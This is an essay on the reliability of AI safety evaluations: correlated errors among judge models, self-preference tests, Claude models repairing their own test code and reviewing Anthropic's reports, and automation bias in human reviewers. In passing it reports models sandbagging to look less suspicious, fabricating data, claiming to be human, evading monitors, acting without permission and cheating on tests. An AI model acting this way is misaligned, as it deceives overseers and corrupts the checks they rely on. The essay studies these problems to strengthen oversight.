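Suppose two judges each miss 10 percent of real problems, and staff read every transcript that either of them flags. If the misses are independent, both judges miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is higher. For two judges with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their misses:

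joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two judges each miss 10 percent of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent, of all problems. The second judge catches only 36 of every 100 problems the first one missed, while an independent judge would catch 90.

Whether a third judge helps depends on why the first two fail together. One simple explanation fits these numbers exactly: 6.25 percent of problems are invisible to every judge of this kind, and each judge misses 4 percent of the rest at random. Adding judges then has the following effect:

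| Number of judges | Problems all of them miss, if independent | Problems all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.26% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 6.25% |

Running ten judges costs five times as much as running two and finds only 15 more of every 10,000 problems. Extra copies of a judge can remove random misses, but the overall miss rate can't fall below the share of problems that every copy misses. Extra judges also add false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, a second judge with a specificity of 99 percent would raise false alarms from 999 to nearly 2,000 if the two judges' false alarms were independent.

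For known kinds of misconduct, a developer can use planted cases to estimate the correlation between two judges' misses. Suppose each judge misses 10 of the same 100 planted transcripts. If the misses were independent, the judges would share about one. Six shared misses would imply a correlation of about 0.56.

A less accurate second judge can be the better choice if it shares fewer misses with the first. If the second judge misses 20 percent of problems, and its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first judge's, the two together miss 3.2 percent, half the rate with the more accurate but more similar judge. The developer should therefore compare candidates by the misses they share with the first judge.

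### How similar models' mistakes are

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), researchers developed a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. Like kappa, the new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), removes the agreement that chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

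If two unrelated models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, both will be right on 64 percent of questions and they will pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent, so they will agree on 65.3 percent by chance. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80 percent, their CAPA is about 0.42. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts. An older measure treated two models as alike whenever both were wrong, but CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a confident answer and a near guess don't count as full agreement.

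Goel's team then had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, with 51 percent compared to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

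Shared errors could explain why the judges gave similar models higher scores, even if the judges had no preference for them. A judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would give that answer itself, and similar models give the same wrong answers. A safety evaluator faces much the same problem when it decides whether an action was acceptable.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, AI judges will become less independent of each other as models improve and developers rely more on those judges. The study is correlational. It also measures similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so readers can't infer from it how often two current models miss the same deception in a long transcript.

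*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same year, found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. On this second set, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models again had more similar errors.

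Choosing an evaluator from a different company does not ensure that its errors will differ from those of the model it judges. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions that it had got wrong itself. This understatement is a particular problem when an older model vets a more capable successor.

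Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a panel drawn from several companies avoids the problem. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

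effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, and the result stays below 2.6 no matter how many similar judges are added. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

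Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the majority isn't always wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4 and 5.8. Classifying sentences is very different from reading agents' transcripts, but the result is a good reason not to assume that models from different companies give independent opinions.

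Other recent evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations probably exaggerate the models' similarity, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

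### What a self-preference test can show

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own or its family's output more favourably than other models' output. It is hard to measure because the output it prefers may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that did not separate bias from real differences in quality.

Anthropic avoided this difficulty in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, by changing only the stated author of the work being judged. Judge models scored made-up transcripts for safety on a ten-point scale. In some, an agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The instructions attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another leading model. A small Claude model that was not one of the judges had actually written every transcript, so no judge could recognise its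 own work.

Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts it had been told were Claude's, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of four versions of the test. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was under 0.1, which Anthropic could not distinguish from zero.

In an older test, Anthropic asked Claude models to choose the best AI model from a set of benchmark scores, or the best of several poems. A control version used code names to hide which model each set of scores or poem belonged to. Opus 4.5 favoured itself less than other recent Claude models did, and on the benchmark scores it was biased against itself. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has no separate section on self-preference.

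A small average difference can hide larger effects on individual transcripts. An average difference of 0.2 points could come from a two-point shift on one transcript in ten, which is enough to move a case below the score at which staff read it. A developer should therefore also report how many verdicts the label changed.

Even a self-preference score of exactly zero would not show that a judge's errors are independent of the target's. Suppose an agent gives itself administrator rights to finish a task, and the judge considers this reasonable and scores the transcript 9 out of 10 for safety. If the judge gives a 9 under both labels, it shows no self-preference but is wrong both times. Two judges could both pass the test and miss exactly the same cases. A judge could also add half a point to everything labelled Claude and still make mistakes unlike those of any other Claude model. Measuring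 shared errors requires transcripts with known answers and a count of the cases that both models get wrong.

### The criticism of Opus 4.8's evaluators

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and announced that its rates of misaligned behaviour were substantially lower than those of Opus 4.7 and similar to those of Mythos Preview. Both of those models had helped to assess Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised the new model's training transcripts and scored how well it followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards took part in the automated audit, which ran about 2,600 sessions.

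The criticism is that agreement among such closely related models mostly shows that the model family is consistent. Anthropic acknowledged that the constitution scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases, but relied on its self-preference test as evidence that the effect was small. That test measures the effect of a label, so it does not address the criticism about shared reasoning. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues more generally that agreement alone cannot show whether two models agree because each has reasoned well, because both saw the test questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits.

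The little direct evidence available does not support the argument that a model is better at detecting misconduct by models from its own family, though the argument is plausible. A Claude model, for example, might recognise the phrases that another Claude model tends to use before it claims to have finished something it hasn't. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), judges had to identify the right answer from accounts that Qwen2.5-7B had written. Qwen2.5-7B gained 51.5 percent over its baseline when it read its own accounts, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family, gained 73.3 percent. The small Qwen model may simply be a weaker reader, but the much larger Qwen2.5-72B also did no better than DeepSeek, scoring 0.840 against 0.857. The experiment did not involve judging misconduct, but it counts against the simplest arguments both for and against using a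 related evaluator, because it found no favouritism within the family either.

Another reply is that models from other companies are trained on much of the same public text, so using them as evaluators instead would achieve less than critics expect. Kohli's results support this, showing that an outside model is an imperfect check, but it can still find problems that a related model missed.

Anthropic can also point to outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, though it ran most of the evaluations itself. Another point in its favour is that simple self-preference would have made Opus 4.7 favour its own transcripts over its successor's. Where Opus 4.7 graded both, that bias would have hidden some of the improvement.

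The criticism is a good reason to be less confident in the assessment, but it isn't evidence that Opus 4.8 behaves worse than Anthropic reported. People and an unrelated model could check the assessment by labeling a few hundred of the same transcripts, including ones that no Claude model had flagged. If they found almost nothing new, most of the objection would no longer apply.

### Comparing the remedies

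Using a judge from another family is the easiest change. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether a second model could correct judgements that misleading cues had distorted. When the cues appealed to authority, a second Qwen model raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on factual questions from 66.5 to 74.0 percent. GPT-4o did better than the second Qwen model on three of the four kinds of cue, but the best outside model varied with the kind of cue, so a developer has to test several candidates on its own cases. A developer that is unwilling to send confidential transcripts to a competitor can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

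An older model that the developer knows well has other advantages. Nobody has adjusted it since the new target appeared, and if the developer keeps it unchanged, they can use it to check whether newer evaluators have become more lenient. But it may not understand what a more capable model is doing. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests on Mythos Preview, looking for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed. A researcher reviewed the 20 with the highest scores and found one real case, in which the model had gained access to the correct answers and chose a less accurate submission to look less suspicious. The transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 did not flag could still contain other cases.

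Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistically correcting for the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct labels needed by at most half. A developer that uses its older models to vet its newest one should therefore expect to keep paying for human labels.

Where possible, the best remedy is a check that involves no language model, such as a bank's payment record, because it is unlikely to share a model's blind spots. Such checks also work for code. Anthropic gave models programming tasks with visible tests and withheld other tests covering slightly different cases. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones had probably been written to fit the tests rather than to solve the task. By this measure, Opus 4.1 cheated on 7 percent of tasks, Haiku 4.5 on 3 percent, Sonnet 4.5 on 1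 percent and Opus 4.5 on none. A model-based classifier ranked the four in the same order but gave higher rates for Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, at 14 and 6 percent. The agreement on order is reassuring, and staff can read the solutions on which the two methods disagree. Hidden tests cannot, however, establish whether an agent meant to deceive someone.

Human ratings are needed when a judge model may share the biases of the model it evaluates. People have biases too, but theirs differ from the ones that models share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Using several judge models did not remove this shared bias. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated much more strongly with response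 length than people's did (0.87 against 0.44).

None of these remedies fully stops developers from adjusting a model until it passes. If staff see every result and keep making repairs, they can eventually fit the agent to an unrelated judge model, a payment check or a panel of people. Preventing this requires a test that the developers have not seen. An outside body could write the scenarios, run them shortly before release and report only the failure rate and how serious the failures were. The drawback is that engineers cannot repair a failure that nobody describes to them. The outside body can share the details after the release decision, but it then needs new scenarios for the next version. If the agent fails and the developer tries again, the report should include the number of attempts, because each one gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass by luck.

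## Using a model to draft or review a safety report

After the tests, people have to turn the results into a report that others can check. A language model can help by repairing the software that produces the figures, writing the text, or looking for faults in a draft. Anthropic has described three occasions in 2026 on which Claude models repaired test software or criticised a draft. These cases show what can happen, but not how often such help goes well, because there are only three and the company chose to disclose them.

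### A model that repaired its own tests

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Claude Code is a tool that lets Claude read, edit and run programs. Opus 4.6 could therefore have affected its own system card before anyone started writing it.

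Anthropic itself pointed out that a misaligned model could tamper with the software meant to measure its capabilities. For example, it could make a grading program reject correct answers to questions about biological weapons, so that the model looked less dangerous than it was. Anthropic added that as models improve and schedules stay short, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

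The company did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6 because it believed that models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

The second reason may be circular. If the search for dangerous goals ran on software that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair, a model that had tampered with the software could also have hidden the evidence. The first reason does not depend on the model's own results, but it is a general expectation, and this model could be an exception.

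Two other findings in the same system card slightly weaken the assurance. Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without triggering automated monitors, and it sometimes took risky actions in coding work without the user's permission. Anthropic considered neither serious enough to affect the release, but both matter more in a model that can edit its own tests than in one that only answers questions.

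The UK AI Security Institute, Andon Labs and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also examined Opus 4.6, so the evaluation was not completely circular. To the extent that they used their own software, the model had no opportunity to change it.

Ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem than sabotage. A model asked to fix a broken test may delete the check that fails. Evaluation software also contains errors that nobody notices before a release. In the weeks after publishing the card, Anthropic lowered three benchmark scores because an improved detector had found cases of cheating that the original had missed. The largest correction was 0.24 percentage points. The benchmarks tested general ability rather than safety, and Anthropic did not link the missed cases to code that Opus 4.6 had written.

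Anthropic's account does not list the changes Opus 4.6 made or give the number that a person reviewed, so outsiders can't judge how much the changes mattered. A developer could find out with little effort by keeping a copy of the scoring code from before the model's changes and scoring the same transcripts with both versions. If 40 of 10,000 transcripts received different scores, someone could read those 40 and decide which version was right. The comparison would not reveal changes to the code that runs the tests and saves the transcripts, so a person would have to read those changes.

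### A draft compared with the internal record

In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review a near-final version of the alignment section of Opus 4.7's system card. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with that card nine days after announcing that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The commentary *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* describes the review and quotes from it.

Anthropic told Mythos Preview that it wanted the section to be "a broadly accurate summary of the state of our internal investigations" and gave the model access to relevant internal Slack discussions. The model had to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations, important concerns that the draft left out, and any other serious shortcomings.

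Mythos Preview wrote that the section "is a fair summary". The draft disclosed the three problems that had received the most attention inside the company. Opus 4.7 showed more signs than earlier models of recognising that it was being tested, and it handled some kinds of misuse worse. It also became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being in a test, and the increase was slightly larger than in previous models.

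Mythos Preview also criticized the section in its review. It found some of the summary points at the top "milder" than the detailed text below them, or than the words researchers had used while working. It noted that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure" and would have liked more time to explain the results about test recognition. They also had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Mythos Preview advised readers to keep these limitations in mind when weighing the overall conclusions.

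The card's executive summary shows how a summary can soften a finding. It describes the effect of the suppression experiment as "modest overall" but doesn't explain why the results worried the researchers. The detailed section uses nearly the same phrase, but also calls the results "moderately concerning", because some of the model's apparent honesty may depend on circumstances that look like a test. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 made up data, claimed to be human, and planted invented security flaws in a program after failing to find real ones.

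Anthropic printed the review in full and broadly agreed with it, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. It also released the model. Printing the criticism helped readers, who could not otherwise have known that the authors wanted more time. But the company could have told them this in its own words, and when a report needs a caveat about unfinished work, that is also a reason to consider finishing the work.

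Mythos Preview had compared a draft with what staff had written to each other, so the words "fair summary" describe how well the draft matched those discussions, though they are easy to misread as approval of the model. If the staff had all overlooked the same danger, the draft would have matched their discussions perfectly and still been wrong. This kind of comparison is much more likely to expose a problem that a company knows about and leaves out than one it doesn't know about.

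Even as a test of candour, the review depends on what Mythos Preview could see. Someone at Anthropic had to decide which Slack discussions were relevant, and staff may have raised some doubts only in meetings with no written record. Mythos Preview also belongs to the same family as the model whose assessment it was reviewing, so both models may find the same things unremarkable.

### A reviewer that could see the redactions

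Anthropic repeated the exercise on a larger scale for its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels and documents and to its codebase. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model had to determine whether the draft misrepresented, left out or excessively redacted what the company knew.

Mythos 5 began by declaring a conflict of interest, as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the section candid and largely faithful, but said that part of the text was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism the argument relied on to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Finally, it criticised Anthropic for removing every detail of an incident that Mythos 5 considered among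 the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details.

Thezvi also raises a related concern about Goodhart's law, that developers may end up fitting their models to the tests. The report plays this concern down, but thezvi notes that Mythos 5's review disputes this, citing two other passages in the report. One concerns the misconfigured filters that had let transcripts of misbehaving models into the training data. A careful reader of the finished report could have noticed the same tension without special access.

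Readers cannot judge the criticism of the redaction, however, because they cannot see the deleted passage. They have only Mythos 5's claims that an important incident is missing and that Anthropic could have described it safely. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redaction that Mythos 5 underestimated. An outside reviewer with the same access as the model could settle the matter without making the incident public.

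Mythos 5 also revealed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This is useful to know because a one-word rating doesn't show whether people disagreed about it. Developers should report such disagreements themselves.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it published the report anyway. There is no sign that the review changed any conclusion. The rating went up, but Mythos 5 was describing a decision that staff had already argued about, so its review probably didn't cause the increase.

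thezvi found a further problem, in the logic of the argument. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose as "low", but also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" for misalignment as a whole. The total can't be smaller than one of its parts. None of the three criticisms that The Next Web describes is about this. Mythos 5 might have found the error if someone had asked it whether the argument was valid, but Anthropic had asked whether the draft was faithful to what the company knew.

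Such reviews now seem to be routine at Anthropic. Its February card for Opus 4.6 had no section for one, but its 1 September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section of about a page. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* warns, about a different method, that readers examine results carefully while the method is experimental but tend to accept them at face value once it becomes standard. The same could easily happen with a page headed "Claude's review of this assessment", especially if the review usually begins by calling the assessment fair.

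### A review that questioned the argument

People have reviewed Anthropic's reports too. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

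Much of the disagreement was about a survey of Anthropic's staff. According to the system card for Opus 4.6, the model had roughly reached the scores above which Anthropic had decided in advance that benchmarks alone could not rule out dangerous research ability. The company therefore relied mainly on the survey and on qualitative impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks. None of the 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at the company with current or near-future tools.

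METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was a problem. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The sample was so small that even if the 16 respondents had been chosen at random from the staff, a result of zero would be compatible with up to 17 percent of all staff believing that the model could do the job, at the 95 percent confidence level.

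The system card also reports that some of the same participants thought Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher if it had sufficiently powerful supporting software. In one automated test, an experimental setup of this kind more than doubled the model's performance. The answer "no" therefore depended partly on how capable each participant imagined the supporting software to be.

METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". If it belonged to the question about entry-level jobs, 15 people had said no rather than 16, and the 17 percent above would become 18. The mistake is tiny, but it suggests that nobody had carefully compared the summary with the raw answers. An assistant with access to those answers could have made the comparison in seconds, and a person could have confirmed the result almost as quickly.

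METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on models that fully automate research and left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before that stage, which could add to the danger. Comparing a draft with survey answers or Slack messages would not necessarily reveal such a gap, because the draft can summarise a company's reasoning accurately and still repeat all its omissions.

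METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. From the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. A single verdict of "agree" or "disagree" would have hidden that the report's evidence was not enough to support its conclusion. A report can reach the right conclusion for inadequate reasons, and a company that relies on the same reasons for its next, more capable model may be wrong about the risk.

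METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, along with other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning of progress. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the version that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR rejected an argument, while the two Claude models called the drafts they reviewed fair and largely faithful. This difference doesn't show that people make better critics than models, because the reviewers worked on different documents and answered different questions. METR asked whether the evidence justified the conclusion, while the Claude models had to check whether a draft matched the company's internal record. METR is also not part of Anthropic, which may matter more than whether the reviewer is human.

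A developer could make a fairer comparison by giving a model and an outside team the same draft, evidence and questions, then counting the valid objections that each raised and the other missed. Using METR's published review as the answer key would be risky with a recent model, because the model's training data may include it. Fable 5.1, for example, has training data up to June 2026. The developer would need an unpublished review.

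### Citations that nobody had opened

A case from outside AI safety shows what can go wrong when people use a model to help prepare a report and nobody checks the details. In 2025, the Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on unemployment benefits. The review was fairly close to a safety assessment, since an outside firm was judging whether an automated system worked as it should.

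The government published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a book to a law professor who had never written it. It also cited other research that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the government replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The errors are typical of a language model, though Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the tool had caused them.

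The government department that had commissioned the report said that its substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but Rudge observed that the corrected version replaced some of the false references with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. If a writer can replace the evidence for a sentence without reconsidering the sentence, the writer probably didn't base it on that evidence.

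These errors were among the easiest to catch, because anyone can discover a false citation by looking up the source. Safety reports more often cite internal test runs, incident logs and survey data that outsiders can't open. If Deloitte's references had been to confidential files, Rudge could not have found the problem. Few readers will be able to check such references after publication, so the developer has to check them beforehand.

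### Rules for drafting and criticism

Before the assistant writes any prose, a person should list the report's claims and the evidence for each. For the bill-paying agent, the claim that staff confirmed 12 unauthorised payments would come with the 12 session numbers and the matching entries from the test bank. A claim that the tests revealed no other kind of harm needs a description of the search, including how many sessions people read themselves. The assistant can then turn the list into readable text, keeping the references. If a factual sentence in the draft has no reference, someone has to find the evidence or delete the sentence.

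Somebody also has to open the references and check that they support the text. If a report contains 300 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 25 hours. Checking a random 60 takes five hours and will almost certainly expose careless drafting, since if 15 of the 300 claims are false, the sample has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one. But if only three are false, the sample misses all of them about half the time, and the release decision may depend on one of those three. People should therefore check every claim that could change the decision and a random sample of the rest.

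The summary needs a separate check because it can be too reassuring even if every sentence in it is true. An assistant can place each summary point beside the strongest statement on the same subject in the detailed text. A person can then decide whether wording from that text, such as "moderately concerning", should also appear in the summary. This check should come after the last edit, since editors may soften the wording again.

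The model that criticises a draft should not be the one that wrote it. Anthropic already applies this principle to people. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote the report on dangerous capabilities, and the separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised it. At a minimum, a model critic should work in a new session where it can't see the conversation that produced the draft, because models judge an action more leniently when they appear to have taken it themselves. Using a model from another family is better still.

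The critic should read the underlying records and list the most important concerns in them before it sees the draft, because the draft's selection of topics may influence what it looks for. It should also judge separately whether the draft matches the records and whether the records justify the conclusion. The instructions given to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mainly covered the first question, while METR's strongest objections concerned the second.

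Criticism also has to arrive early enough to make a difference. Anthropic was short of time in all three of its cases. Staff used Opus 4.6 to repair its tests under time pressure, wanted longer to explain the results in the Opus 4.7 assessment, and would have dealt with two of Mythos 5's criticisms more fully given more time. A model can review a long report in under half an hour, but people may need days to investigate what it finds. The developer should schedule those days before setting a release date. Staff should then answer every objection in writing, by correcting the draft, explaining why the objection is wrong or admitting that the question is still open. Whoever approves the report should see both the objections and the answers.

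A developer that publishes a model's review should also publish the exact instructions given to the model, the model's version, and a description of what it could and could not read. Without these, readers can't tell whether the absence of an objection means anything. METR set a good example by publishing both versions of its review, each with an appendix explaining how the review was done and how the versions differed.

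Readers also need to know how many times the developer ran the review. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of leaving out a particular criticism on each run, and the runs are independent. If staff run it five times, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one review leaves out the criticism, and they could publish only that review. If they publish all five, there is only a 0.2 percent chance that the criticism is missing from every review. The developer should commit to publishing every run before it sees the first result.

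Some of the material a critic reads will be confidential, but it can still be described. For example, the description "all incident reports from March to June, except two that contain customers' data" shows readers what the review covered without revealing anything in the reports.

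## Designing human review that catches the assistant's errors

In the invented release case, staff read all 60 sessions that the assistant had flagged and confirmed only 12, so they weren't accepting its answers blindly. But a reviewer who has agreed with an assistant several hundred times in a row may stop checking its answers. The log entry "approved by a person" is the same whether the person studied the transcript or just clicked a button. The surest way to find out whether reviewers notice errors is to show them some on purpose, as researchers have done since the early 1990s by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

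### Missing a problem and following bad advice

People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the agent pays a bill without permission, the assistant passes the session, and nobody opens it. People make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice although other available evidence contradicts it. This happens if the assistant reports that the customer approved the payment and a reviewer agrees, although the transcript on screen contains no approval.

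Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who never look at evidence contradicting the machine from people who see it and defer to the machine anyway. Giving the reviewer the transcript may help with the first problem but not the second. On their account, a person shows automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available. A reviewer who receives only the assistant's summary has nothing to check it against, so the fault lies with whoever designed the review.

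### Earlier experiments with other tools

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

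The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed the instruction in 3.92 of them on average. The report's discussion gives 65 percent accuracy on the unannounced events for students with the aid, although 2.44 misses would mean 59 percent. Both figures are far below the 97 percent that students without the aid achieved.

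The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On average, they underrated the aid, thinking it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Telling reviewers that an assistant is fallible is therefore unlikely to be enough. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

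Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. In a 1992 simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots who used it shut the engine down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

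| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they combine the help from one with the harm from the other. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the AI system was simulated and that the results cannot be applied directly to practice. The experiment still shows that people with years of training can agree with a wrong answer even when they have the evidence in front of them.

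Safety reviewers usually have more time than the students did, since a transcript stays on the screen until they close it. But they are less able to catch omissions, because the students could see every gauge, while a reviewer who opens only flagged sessions never sees the rest. This is another reason to read a random sample of unflagged sessions.

### Experiments with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for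 the group that received unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

If that score covers all six cases and the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70 percent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training alone did not protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped at all.

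*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the two experiments closest to AI safety work. Both tested whether people can judge a model's answers to questions they could not easily answer themselves. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They got 55 percent right before consulting the model and 71 percent right afterwards. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying it.

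In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They probably found support for some of its claims and took that as support for its conclusion. The freelancers got 73 to 74 percent right, and ten people who never saw the model's answers got 73 percent. Two of those ten outscored all 106. Both studies used OpenAI models from 2023, and few of the participants were experts, so the exact figures may not apply to a safety team with a current model. There is still a serious risk that research will strengthen such a team's wrong beliefs, because its members also start from a verdict and then look for evidence.

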